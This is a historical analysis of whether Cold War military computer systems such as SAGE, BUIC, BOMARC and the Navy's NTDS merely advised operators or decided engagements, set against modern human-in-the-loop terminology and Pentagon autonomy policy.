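# Did Cold War military computers decide or only advise? Automated command systems and their lessons for later ones

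## What it means for a computer to recommend, decide or fire

Automated command systems are military computer systems that collect reports from radars and other sensors, track the objects detected, and help direct weapons against them. Armed forces have built them since the 1950s, first for air defence and later for warships, bombing, missile defence and nuclear warning. They differ in how much they leave to people. Some only display information, others recommend a target and a weapon to an operator, and some can select a target and fire at it without further human action.

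Computers have sometimes done more than recommend. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, notes that many countries already had defences that respond automatically to incoming munitions. The first automatic firing modes on warships and missile batteries date from the 1970s. For a particular system, it is harder to say which parts of an engagement the computer carried out and what a person could still do about it. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from detection to impact. Saying that a computer "decided" an engagement means that its output settled whether the weapon fired at that target, without anyone having to act in between, and does not imply that the computer thought.

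When asked whether a computer decided or only advised, officials often say that there was a human in the loop, but the phrase is too vague to settle the question. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revised American targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present, but both statements could be true of the same system at the same time if a person who only watches counts as being in the loop. Before the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*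 that the policy did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase.

### The engagement sequence

An engagement runs through a sequence of steps: detect, identify, rank, assign a weapon, authorise, launch, guide and stop. Suppose an aircraft approaches a warship at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it at 240 kilometres. A computer joins the radar echoes into a track, a running estimate of the aircraft's position, course and speed. The crew or the computer then tries to identify the track. The aircraft may answer a coded radio challenge as a friend, its path may match an airliner's flight plan, or there may be no answer and no match. If there are other tracks, the crew or the computer ranks them all by danger, for instance by how soon each could reach the ship, and assigns a launcher or a gun to this one. (Engineers call the ranking and assignment together threat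 evaluation and weapon assignment.) Someone with the power to authorise the shot does so, or has already done so through a standing rule. The missile is launched, and a radar on the ship or a seeker in the missile's nose steers it to the target. The crew or the computer may be able to stop the engagement by holding fire before launch or by destroying the missile in flight.

The time available for all this depends on how far away the aircraft is when the crew detect it. Suppose the ship's missile averages 900 metres a second and must reach the aircraft at least 9 kilometres from the ship. The missile takes 10 seconds to fly that far, and the aircraft covers 3 kilometres in that time, so the crew must launch by the time the aircraft is 12 kilometres away. If they detect it at 240 kilometres, they have 760 seconds, or nearly thirteen minutes. If it flies low and the curve of the earth hides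 it until it is 30 kilometres away, they have 60 seconds for everything from identification to launch. With the same crew and equipment, an officer who studies each track before approving a launch may manage well with thirteen minutes but be far too slow with one. This is the usual military argument for letting computers fire.

Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the others to people. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe two weapons that do this differently. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves, and some also navigate, but they do not choose their targets. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun picks out targets by itself with motion detectors but does not fire on its own. A computer may therefore guide a missile without having any part in the decision to launch it, and the sophistication of the guidance is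 no evidence of who chose the target.

American policy classifies a weapon partly by whether a person selects its targets. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is "semi-autonomous" so long as an operator selects the individual target or the "specific target group", even if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot and guides the missile to the target. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a model of aircraft does not. An officer who orders fire on every aircraft of a certain type has therefore left the selection to the weapon.

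### Approval, veto and enabling

A person can control the authorising step in several ways. Under approval, the computer proposes a specific engagement and waits for a person to approve it. Under veto, the computer proceeds with a specific engagement unless a person vetoes it in time. Under enabling, a person switches on automatic operation in advance, and the computer then selects targets and fires at them within set rules. Veto and enabling are both automatic modes. The computer does the least under decision support, where it supplies information or a recommendation and nothing fires until a person acts on it.

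The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing, because he is busy, asleep or dead.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Loop term | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Nothing fires | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, where the weapons policy applies at all |
| Approval | Nothing fires | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | The weapon fires at the proposed target | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
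| Enabling | The weapon fires at whatever meets the rules | On the loop if someone is watching and can stop it, otherwise out of the loop | Autonomous; also operator-supervised if someone can stop it |

The loop terms in the table follow Human Rights Watch's definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command, one with a human on the loop fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop fires without any human input. These terms match the Pentagon's categories only roughly. The American term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), while Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Two people can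 therefore agree on how a missile battery works and still classify it differently. Other writers use the terms in other ways. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation, orientation and action in war while the decision still requires a human "on the loop". By Human Rights Watch's definition, a weapon with a human on the loop can fire without waiting for that human.

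A system's category also depends on how its users run it, not on the hardware alone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who can veto the drone's actions, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. The drone could run under veto but reportedly ran under approval because of the procedure its users followed. Users can change such a procedure overnight without altering the machine.

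### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Engineers had a finer scale long before the loop terms became common in arguments about weapons. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which run in substance as follows:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
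3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
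8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to tell the human.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to tell the human.

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, level 5 is approval, and level 6 is veto. Enabling falls somewhere at level 7 or above, but it doesn't match any one level exactly.

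The scale came out of research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles with manipulator arms. In a typical task, an arm unscrewed a nut from a bolt and dropped it in a box. If the arm fumbled, the operator pressed a stop button and tried again. Sheridan later took the subject into military command, where Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed appropriate levels of automation among ten difficulties for the people who supervise networked forces. But the original ten levels suit weapons poorly. They rate a whole job with a single number, though each of the eight steps in the aircraft example could have a different one. A homing missile steers at level 7 or above after a launch that a person may have ordered at level 1, and averaging the two would be meaningless. Three of the levels differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, which matters little to a crew standing beside the launcher.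 Level 6 assumes "plenty of time", but people usually automate weapons because time is short. The scale also has no separate place for the officer who writes or accepts the firing rules an hour before any target appears.

### Command, fire control and authority

Much of the confusion about what military computers did comes from conflating command systems with fire-control systems. A command system, such as the U.S. Navy's Naval Tactical Data System of the early 1960s, combines many tracks into one picture and helps a commander decide which ship, aircraft or battery should deal with which threat. A fire-control system aims one weapon. It uses the target's range, bearing and speed to calculate where to point the weapon so that the shell or missile meets the target. If an aircraft is crossing at 300 metres a second and a shell takes 4 seconds to reach it, the gun must be aimed at a point 1,200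 metres ahead of the aircraft. Gunners can't reliably make this calculation by eye, but a gunner who leaves it to a machine still decides whether to shoot.

Command involves authority as well as information. The Pentagon's dictionary, as Simonetti and Tripodi quote it, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces in the accomplishment of a mission. Part of that authority is release authority, the legal or command power to permit the use of a weapon. The person at the console may not hold it. The U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes between those who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct it and those who operate the weapon. It requires all of them to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, and against what, troops may use force. The separation between the operator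 and the holder of release authority is greatest for nuclear weapons.

No computer holds release authority. A commander can, however, express a permission as a rule that a programmer writes into software, such as "fire on any aircraft within 40 kilometres that gives no friendly reply and is descending towards the ship". The commander still holds the authority, but the computer determines whether a particular aircraft meets the rule. Firlej and Taeihagh caution that some rules of engagement are classified and may contain further instructions to operators. For that reason, it is often easier to establish what a switch did than who had orders to use it.

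### Two hard cases

An operator who approves every proposal within two seconds is still formally giving approval, since nothing fires without him. But the American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, conceded that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little, if any, judgment. Jeffrey Thurnher, a U.S. Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch cites as a supporter of autonomous weapons, likewise held that "rubber stamp" oversight would be ineffective. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

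If a share *e* of the computer's proposals are mistaken, and the operator catches a share *r* of the mistakes, then a share *e*(1 − *r*) of all proposals end as mistaken engagements. With 200 proposals, of which 5 per cent are wrong, an operator who catches eight mistakes in ten lets 2 through. One who catches none lets through all 10, as many as if the weapon had fired by itself. Approval within two seconds does not prove that *r* is zero, because an operator who has watched a track for ten minutes may need no longer than that to press the button. Better evidence would be how often he refused, whether he saw anything besides the computer's own summary, and what would have happened to him if he had refused. The arrangement counts as approval whether or not he catches mistakes, but finding out whether it adds anything to the computer's choice requires such evidence.

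An officer who switches on an automatic mode for one hour, and sets the sector and the kinds of target, has exercised judgment. The American delegation had this sort of thing in mind when it said that judgment "can be implemented through the use of automation". She is also answerable for what happens in that hour. But she has not selected any particular aircraft, and the weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's own definition, because once activated it can select and engage targets without further intervention. This is best described as a human authorising the shooting and the computer deciding each engagement. She hands over far more in an hour beside a civil air route than in an hour over empty ocean with an enemy raid on its way.

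It also matters whether the officer stays at the console. Firlej and Taeihagh compare a Weapon A, which nobody can override after the initial settings, with a Weapon B, which a person can override but only within a very short time, and they ask whether a human really controls B. That depends on what the person can notice and do in the time allowed, and an officer is poorly placed to catch a mistake after a long, uneventful watch. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) describes the jobs that automation had by then created as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

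### The questions to ask of each system

Labels such as "automatic" and "advisory" settle little, then, and a description of any system from the 1950s onwards should answer these questions instead:

- Who or what identifies the target?
- Who or what assigns the weapon?
- Who authorises the engagement, and does that permission cover one target or a whole class of them?
- Whose act, or which signal, fires the weapon?
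- Who can stop it, before launch and after?
- How many seconds does each of these people have?

The last answer is the one official accounts most often omit, and it can change the meaning of the others. In the case of the low-flying aircraft, the crew had 60 seconds in all. If the radar and computer take 15 seconds to form a steady track and identification takes another 25, an officer with a veto has 20 seconds to read the display, doubt it and act.

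## SAGE and computer-directed air defence in the 1950s and 1960s

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was the first large command system built around computers. The U.S. Air Force began operating it in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. In the network it replaced, people did every step by voice and by hand. Keesler Technical Training Center's *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), an Air Force textbook on SAGE's backup system, describes the routine. A radar operator watched his scope for moving echoes and called out the range and bearing of each one to a plotter, who marked it on a large vertical board. Others compared the track with flight plans on file and passed it by voice to neighbouring stations and to a higher headquarters, which could order fighters to take off. A controller then guided the pilot towards the target by radio.

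Plots of fast bombers were soon out of date. A bomber flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a two-minute-old mark is sixteen miles behind the aircraft. Large raids lengthened the delay. If a plotter needs ten seconds to hear and mark each position, thirty tracks take five minutes, and the first bomber has flown forty miles by the time the plotter returns to it. Tests by about 1950 indicated that voice reports and hand plotting could not keep the picture accurate enough to direct fighters in a large attack.

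After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force tried several defences against Soviet bombers. One was the Ground Observer Corps, which at its peak had 305,000 volunteers watching the sky from 8,000 posts. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a lecture transcript from The Computer Museum History Center, the historian Paul Edwards judged their reports nearly useless because the bombers would have arrived before anyone could verify a sighting. A better solution came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the engineer Jay Forrester was building a digital computer called Whirlwind. He had begun it as the controller for a flight simulator, so it had to respond as fast as events happened. Most other digital computers of the time did scientific calculations with no such deadline. MIT connected Whirlwind to radars for a trial called the Cape Cod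 System, which could handle 32 tracks, and the results persuaded the Air Force to build the whole SAGE network. By the museum's count, SAGE had 22 centres. Each had over 49,000 vacuum tubes and drew three megawatts of power.

### One track through a direction centre

The Air Force film *In Your Defense* shows a direction centre, the building from which a SAGE computer and its crew defended one sector, responding to a surprise attack. Radars send their reports to the centre electronically, and the computer turns them into tracks on the operators' scopes. Tracking operators pass unidentified tracks to identification operators, who determine that they are hostile. An alarm sounds in the weapons section. The Senior Director and the Senior Weapons Director assess the threat, and the track goes to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters. He hands the interception to an intercept director,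 who supervises while signals from the computer steer the jets. The fighters lock on to the bombers and fire rockets, and the computer then guides the fighters home.

The film was publicity and makes identification look simpler and more manual than it was. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), the maker's manual for the SAGE computers, military and commercial flights had to file flight plans, and the computer continuously and automatically matched these with radar returns. It counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course and alerted the crew each time. An aircraft with a Mark X transponder, which answered a coded radio challenge, needed no further checking. The identification operators therefore handled the cases that the computer had not resolved.

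The Keesler textbook gives far more detail on the interception itself. It covers the Back-Up Interceptor Control system, or BUIC, a set of smaller centres meant to take over if an attack destroyed SAGE's. The third version, BUIC III, did similar work with similar computer assistance but a smaller crew. Its weapons directors could both order and supervise an interception, which were separate jobs in SAGE.

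To find out whether a squadron could reach a hostile track, a BUIC director pointed to the track with a light sensor, named the squadron and asked the program for a calculation. In the textbook's example, the program calculates that eight aircraft can take off within five minutes and reach the target in 15 minutes for an attack from astern, with 4,600 pounds of fuel left in each afterwards. The director could ask the same about another squadron and compare the two. The Senior Director decided how many aircraft to send, and had to "rely largely upon his experience". Once the director had chosen, he entered a "Commit" order at his console, and his technician telephoned the air base with the call sign, heading, altitude and radio frequency for a pilot, who then had to take off.

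From there the computer handled most of the interception. In a simple case, a bomber is 60 miles north of the fighter and flying due east at 8 miles a minute, and the fighter flies at 10. If the fighter heads north-east so that 8 of its 10 miles a minute are eastward, it stays directly south of the bomber and closes the gap at 6 miles a minute (since 8² + 6² = 10²). They meet after ten minutes, 80 miles further east. The program solved a harder version of this problem in every cycle, allowing for wind, climb and the fighter's turning circle. It tried combinations of turns and headings, computed how close each would bring the fighter to its target, and chose the quickest that came close enough. It accepted a larger miss while the two aircraft were far apart, because a fighter that corrected for every small wobble in the track would have zigzagged. A radio data link sent the resulting heading,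 speed and altitude to the cockpit display.

The program acted on some of its results automatically and left others to the director. It adjusted the attack speed and altitude when the target manoeuvred, unless the director had set them by hand. If it calculated that the fighter should attack from the front instead, it usually flashed the suggestion and kept to the existing plan until the director accepted it or chose something else. If it found the interception impossible, the director could send the fighter anyway, perhaps because he expected the bomber to turn. He could also override the heading to keep an aircraft away from a populated area. People chose the target and the squadron, and the program chose the final heading in most interceptions.

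### What "semi-automatic" meant

IBM describes SAGE as the means for "semiautomatic processing of data and weapons control" but does not define "semiautomatic". Its manual describes centres where threat evaluation and weapons assignment took place, but does not always distinguish the crew's part from the computer's. The clearest explanation comes later, from the system's users. *SAGE Programming Agency* (1970), 26 NORAD Region's guide to the Air Force unit that maintained the software, states that the subprograms perform their functions "automatically or semi-automatically", depending on how the operators have set their switches. (NORAD was the joint American and Canadian air defence command.) On this account, "semiautomatic" described particular functions, and whether it applied to one could change with the switch settings.

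A semi-automatic function did not necessarily wait for a person's approval. The Keesler textbook calls the transmission of tracks from a BUIC centre to its regional headquarters semi-automatic. Once transmission had started, the program selected every hostile and unknown track and sent it periodically. The Senior Director could add other tracks, but he had no switch to remove a hostile or unknown one. This was harmless because sending a track did not fire a weapon. But the "semi" in SAGE's name does not show that a human approved each use of a weapon, and evidence for that has to come from the weapons procedures.

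The textbook calls the computer and program "merely aids to the director", though it adds that under ideal conditions the program could complete an interception successfully. To make sure that somebody took responsibility for each hostile or unknown track, the program flashed any unassigned one on the Senior Director's scope and sounded an alarm until he gave it to a director. If there were too many tracks for him to handle, he could let the weapons directors commit weapons on their own judgment, so the authority passed to other officers and not to the computer.

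Those officers still depended on the computer for nearly all their information. According to the textbook, operators could never observe the air situation directly and had to work from a "rather highly abstracted version" of it on their displays. If the computer joined two radar echoes into a false track and someone marked it hostile, a director had little on his console to help him catch the mistake. If he sent a fighter, the pilot could check by looking. Fighters often flew just to identify unknown aircraft.

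### BOMARC

BOMARC was a pilotless interceptor that the Air Force launched from the ground and SAGE steered by radio. The first squadron became operational in September 1959, and by the start of 1965 NORAD counted eight squadrons with 243 of the later B-model missiles. According to Ray's official history, *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, the squadrons received only nuclear warheads, which would have been about half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The A model could leave its shelter within two minutes and the B model within 30 seconds. Because it had no pilot to take off, identify the target or turn back, BOMARC is the SAGE weapon for which a computer could most plausibly have made the decision.

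In an IBM advertising film preserved in Duke University's *IBM Computers, 1960s*, the narrator insists that "the officer in charge makes the final decision". An advertisement is weak evidence, but the BUIC procedures support the claim for the order to launch. Only the Senior Director could authorise the use of BOMARCs, and he first had to turn on a safety switch on the wall in front of his console. With the switch off, the connection was broken in the wiring, so his authorisation could not reach the computer and no program could get round the break. A director then had to commit a missile against a particular track already marked hostile. The Senior Director's permission covered a whole class of engagements, like enabling an automatic mode, but a person still chose each target.

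After the Commit order, the process was automatic. The program checked that an interception was possible, selected a missile from the squadron the director had named, and sent the launch commands to the site by data link, without the telephone call used for a fighter. If the target was approaching but still out of range, the program calculated how long to wait, showed a countdown on the director's scope and launched the missile at zero. In Keesler's example, the wait is ten minutes. During the countdown, the program cancelled the launch if the bomber turned away or an operator changed its identity from hostile, and the director could also cancel it. If there was no countdown, the director could not stop the launch once it had begun.

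When the missile reached cruising altitude, the ground computer began transmitting headings to it, and the missile followed them without a person relaying them. The director could redirect it to another hostile track if it had enough flight time left, or send it to circle and wait. Near the target it began a phase called transition, moving to its attack altitude and switching on its homing radar. Ray adds that the warhead armed itself in this last stage and that a fuze set it off when the target came within range. If someone reidentified the target as friendly in the final stages, the computer sent the missile a signal "in an effort to prevent transition", and the director could try to turn it aside with a manual heading, but that wording leaves open the possibility that both would fail.

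The procedures for the two kinds of interceptor in BUIC III compare as follows.

| Step | Fighter with a pilot | BOMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Computer tracks, operators start and correct tracks | Same |
| Identify | Computer matches flight plans, operators classify the rest, pilot can look | Computer and operators only |
| Rank | Senior Director, from the displays | Same |
| Assign a weapon | Director names target and squadron | Director names target and squadron, computer picks the missile |
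| Authorise | Senior Director, or a director he has allowed to commit | Senior Director permits BOMARC use, then a director commits to one target |
| Launch | Telephone order, then the pilot takes off | Computer sends the launch commands |
| Guide | Computer, then the pilot with his own radar | Computer, then the missile's own radar |
| Stop | Director can redirect, pilot can break off | Director can cancel during a countdown, and can redirect in flight until the final stages |

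It is harder to establish who held nuclear release authority. The textbook lists "authorize the employment of nuclear weapons" among the Senior Director's duties, and BOMARC carried only nuclear warheads, so permission to use the missile was in practice permission to use a nuclear weapon. But under the same list he worked within directives from above, and it does not show whether he needed a fresh order from a higher commander or held permission in advance. The rules of engagement would settle this, but censors blanked out the passage on them in the released copy of a NORAD history for the first half of 1959. The President signed the safety rules for the warheads, as Ray explains, but those rules dealt with storage, testing and accidental launch. Two Canadian squadrons received their warheads only after an agreement of October 1963, and the United States kept control of the warheads.

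The Air Force also had to prevent unauthorised launches. The A model needed deliberate action by people in two places, the missile site and the SAGE centre, and seals covered the special switches at the centre. But in January 1962 a safety survey at a B-model squadron in Langley, Virginia, found that one person who knew the system could have launched a missile alone, from either the site's operations centre or the SAGE centre. One way was to insert a false hostile track on certain computer tapes. The Air Force put two-person guards on the vulnerable equipment and the tapes, and in July 1963 it adopted a cheap physical safeguard, a blank telephone plug in the socket through which launch data reached the site. The plug had a red streamer at least ten inches long so that nobody could overlook it. The duty officer at the site had to remove the plug when the SAGE centre properly directed him to.

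Until then, the rule that a human ordered every launch had depended partly on the data in the computer being correct. *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse*, a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, tells a related story about an analyst who worked out that if both telephone lines to a BOMARC site failed, random noise on the dead line would probably match a fire command within two minutes. Two weeks after he reported this, a missile near Washington supposedly raised itself to its firing position. There was apparently little danger of a launch, because the missile also needed a series of valid guidance commands. This account is second-hand and should be treated with caution, but a plug in the socket would have prevented the kind of fault it describes.

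### Army missiles and computer-timed rockets

The Army defended cities and bases with its own Nike missiles, and from the late 1950s it coordinated the batteries through electronic command posts called Missile Master. Each post displayed the tracks in its area, including those SAGE passed to it, and showed which battery was engaging which aircraft. This was meant to keep several batteries from firing at one bomber while another got through. Officers decided whether to fire. At the battery, the commander assigned a track to the target-tracking radar and a launch control officer selected the missile. After launch, a computer at the battery steered the missile by radio for the whole flight and sent the signal that detonated it. Unlike BOMARC, Nike had no homing radar to take over at the end, so the ground computer controlled more of the flight, even though Missile Master mainly distributed information.

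The link between the Air Force and the Army was one of the few places where an Air Force computer ranked threats by itself. The BUIC III program sent tracks to the Army's posts, which by 1968 included the newer BIRDIE and Missile Mentor systems. For posts set to an automatic option, the program selected the tracks itself, and if there were more than the link could carry, it sent those with the highest priority. An Army officer in the BUIC centre monitored the selection, could choose tracks himself and passed on any restrictions on firing. A low-priority track might therefore reach an Army battery late, or not at all by that route, without any officer deciding to leave it out.

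On some interceptors, a computer also fired the weapons. The F-86D and F-89D, jet fighters of the early 1950s, carried unguided rockets to fire in salvos at bombers at night or in cloud. A pilot who approached from the side had only an instant in which to fire and hit the target. At a crossing speed of 250 metres a second, rockets fired half a second late would miss by 125 metres. By the usual account, the pilot steered to keep a dot centred on his radar scope and held down the trigger, and the fire-control computer released the rockets at the moment it had calculated, provided he was still holding the trigger.

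This was approval in the sense used so far, even though the computer sent the firing signal. The pilot had chosen one target and consented to the attack, and the computer only timed the firing to a fraction of a second, which he could not have done himself. Under the Pentagon's current policy, such a weapon would be classed as semi-autonomous.

### Vulnerability and the missing test

SAGE's designers had to worry about whether it would survive an attack long enough to be useful. Many direction centres stood near American bomber bases, which were likely targets for the first Soviet missiles. *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command, records a November 1958 plan for ten hardened "Super Combat Centers", nine in the United States and one in Canada. Each was to control an area about a thousand miles square and could take over from any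 direction centre it supervised. The Air Force abandoned the project after partly developing it and in 1961 adopted BUIC as a cheaper substitute. The BUIC centres had almost no special hardening and relied on being at radar sites away from the expected targets.

Even the handover to the backup system, BUIC, required a person's decision. A SAGE centre automatically sent a message about every 15 seconds to show that it was working. After about two minutes without a message, the BUIC program sounded an alarm, and the Senior Director at the BUIC centre had to find out by telephone or radio whether the SAGE centre or only the line had failed. After four minutes the program reported the SAGE centre as out of action, but the BUIC centre continued only to monitor until the Senior Director switched it to active operation.

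There were also doubts about whether any such system could stop enough bombers. Edwards pointed out that the highest known kill rate in past air warfare was about 10 per cent, in the Battle of Britain. That was enough to win in 1940, but it would have left 90 of 100 nuclear-armed bombers. SAGE was meant to do far better, and a faster picture of the battle surely helped, but it could not by itself overcome jamming, raids below the radar's view or a shortage of fighters. Edwards also argued that the Air Force of the early 1950s relied on attacking Soviet bombers before they took off and did not expect to need a continental defence. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

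In its film, IBM boasts of "many successful tests" of SAGE with BOMARC, which are evidence that a computer could guide a missile to a target aircraft. But no SAGE director ever had to order fire on an attacking bomber before the last working centre, at North Bay in Ontario, shut down in 1982. In a real raid, a director would have faced dozens of tracks, damaged radars and perhaps a nuclear explosion nearby. It is impossible to know how often he would have questioned the computer's picture or simply committed a weapon to whatever flashed on his display.

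## The Naval Tactical Data System and the 1961 case for automatic decisions

The Naval Tactical Data System, or NTDS, was the U.S. Navy's first digital command system at sea. It did for a group of warships much of what SAGE did for a sector of North America. Its computers kept a shared set of tracks, ranked the hostile ones by danger and recommended a weapon to use against each. The Navy began testing it on three ships in October 1961 and approved it for general service in March 1963. David Boslaugh, a retired captain who had been an assistant project officer for the system, wrote its history in a series of chapters for the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW). He relied heavily on letters and interviews from former colleagues, so the history is well informed but sympathetic to the project.

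Before NTDS, crews plotted air attacks by hand, as the Air Force had done before SAGE. Boslaugh writes in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* that each ship covered one wedge of the sky and reported its targets to the others by voice radio. This had worked reasonably well in the Second World War, but the new jets flew almost twice as fast, and exercises in the early 1950s showed that the fleet could not cope with massed jet attacks.

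In 1955, after touring SAGE sites, the radar specialist Commander Irvin McNally proposed putting a computer smaller than SAGE's in every large warship, built with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. A computer as large as SAGE's would have needed its own ship. An enemy would probably have concentrated on that ship, and its loss would have left the whole force blind. McNally wrote the detailed requirements with Commander Edward Svendsen, who had been building codebreaking computers for the Navy. The engineer Seymour Cray did the initial computer design in 1957, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*.

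### Shared tracks

NTDS relied on people to enter aircraft positions into the computer. An operator rolled a ball on the console to move a cursor over a radar echo, pressed a button to enter its position, and repeated this as the aircraft moved. The computer calculated course and speed and displayed a symbol that showed whether the track was friendly, hostile or unidentified. The designers hoped to automate the tracking later, but crews were still entering tracks by hand in the late 1960s. According to Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*, one operator could keep about five tracks accurate for long periods, so a frigate with six operators could handle about 30.

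The ships divided the work to cover more aircraft, and their computers exchanged tracks automatically by radio. ETHW's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, another of Boslaugh's chapters, explains how the programmers kept duplicate tracks off the radio link. The program gave each track a quality score, based mainly on how many recent radar sweeps had produced an entry for it. A ship sent a track only if no other ship had reported it or if its own version had the better score.

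The method depended on an accurate position for every ship. A ship reported each target's position relative to itself, and the receiving computer had to convert it. During the sea trials, errors in the ships' estimated positions grew through the day, and the system sometimes held three separate tracks for one aircraft. An officer would have seen three aircraft on his display, and any recommendation based on those tracks would have contained the same mistake. The programmers hurriedly wrote a routine called gridlock, which used radar to correct the ships' relative positions, and the false tracks disappeared.

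### From ranking to recommendation

The largest program in NTDS handled threat evaluation and weapon assignment. For each hostile or unidentified track, it calculated how close the aircraft would come to a defended ship or area, and when. Suppose two aircraft are each 50 miles from a carrier and fly at 8 miles a minute. One is heading straight for the carrier and will arrive in just over six minutes. The other is 40 miles east and 30 miles north of it, flying due west, and will come no nearer than 30 miles, five minutes from now. The program also took account of speed, altitude, the size of the raid, the weapons the aircraft carried (if known) and whether anyone had confirmed the track as hostile. It then ranked the tracks by all these factors and showed the most dangerous ones to an officer called the ship's weapons coordinator.

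The program then checked which ships and fighters could reach each dangerous target before the target released its weapons. It displayed the ship or fighter it recommended and the expected interception point. The coordinator could ask for trial interceptions by other ships or fighters, choose one of those, or assign extra weapons. Once he had chosen, a line joining the weapon to its target appeared on the displays of every ship in the network. If he sent a fighter, the computer worked out the steering orders, as SAGE's did, and the pilot could let the data link fly the aircraft through its autopilot until the crew saw the target.

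A committee of 13 had set the criteria behind the coordinator's display some years earlier. It collected the existing rules of anti-air warfare and added new ones that used the computer's speed and memory. Its two chairmen were naval officers, and the other 11 members were civilian engineers and scientists. One of the civilians, Alec Radcliffe of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the detailed specification. The coordinator could reject a recommendation, but he did not choose how much an aircraft's altitude or speed counted in the ranking that produced it.

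### Officers' resistance and the firing key

An informal survey by the Navy's headquarters staff found that about 19 in 20 line officers, the ones eligible to command ships, opposed NTDS. The exact proportion is unreliable, but Boslaugh remembers the hostility well. In 1962, officers about to take command of new frigates came to the project office to declare that no computer would tell them what to do or fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. The staff replied that NTDS was an aid to their judgment and would never fire a weapon on its own. Officers could therefore reject its advice, but the staff did not tell them that anyone who refused to switch it on would probably lose his ship. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had made it known that he would tolerate no interference with the project.

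McNally and Svendsen already intended NTDS only to advise in 1955, as Boslaugh reports in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* from interviews with both men. They meant it to rank attackers and recommend weapons, and not to "pull the firing key of a missile system". The interviews took place some forty years later, when the men might have remembered their plans as more modest than they had been. Still, there is no evidence in the history that the Navy cut back a more automatic design to please its captains, so their resistance is probably not why NTDS only advised. The resistance had a clearer effect on how the Navy developed the system. The project managers asked operational commands to nominate the experts who wrote the threat rules, and at one point they had 77 line officers working at the test laboratory in San Diego, partly to win them over.

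Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* reports that several senior officers visited the ships during the sea trials, tried the threat program, and complained of giving up their judgment to a machine. Chandler Swallow, the officer running the tests, kept reminding them that the program gave recommendations, not orders. He came to think that its speed bothered them most, because the answer appeared before they had lifted a finger from the button. He thought they would have been happier if the computer had seemed to think it over.

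The officers had better reason to worry about the software, which failed at least once a day during the trials. On the carrier *Oriskany*, one wrong instruction in a rarely used part of the program occasionally reset a clock and stopped all three computers, a few times in the middle of a simulated mass attack. Programmers ashore took weeks to find it. When the system worked, Swallow judged it ten times faster and more accurate than plotting by hand. He was not neutral, because he had worked in the office that sponsored NTDS, but the system's service off North Vietnam from 1966 supports him. Ships there had to follow about 100 aircraft at a time, and sometimes more than 300. Cruisers with manual plotting were overwhelmed, and the Navy soon gave the job only to ships with NTDS. Even on those ships, crews normally sent a fighter to look at an unidentified aircraft before firing a missile at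 it.

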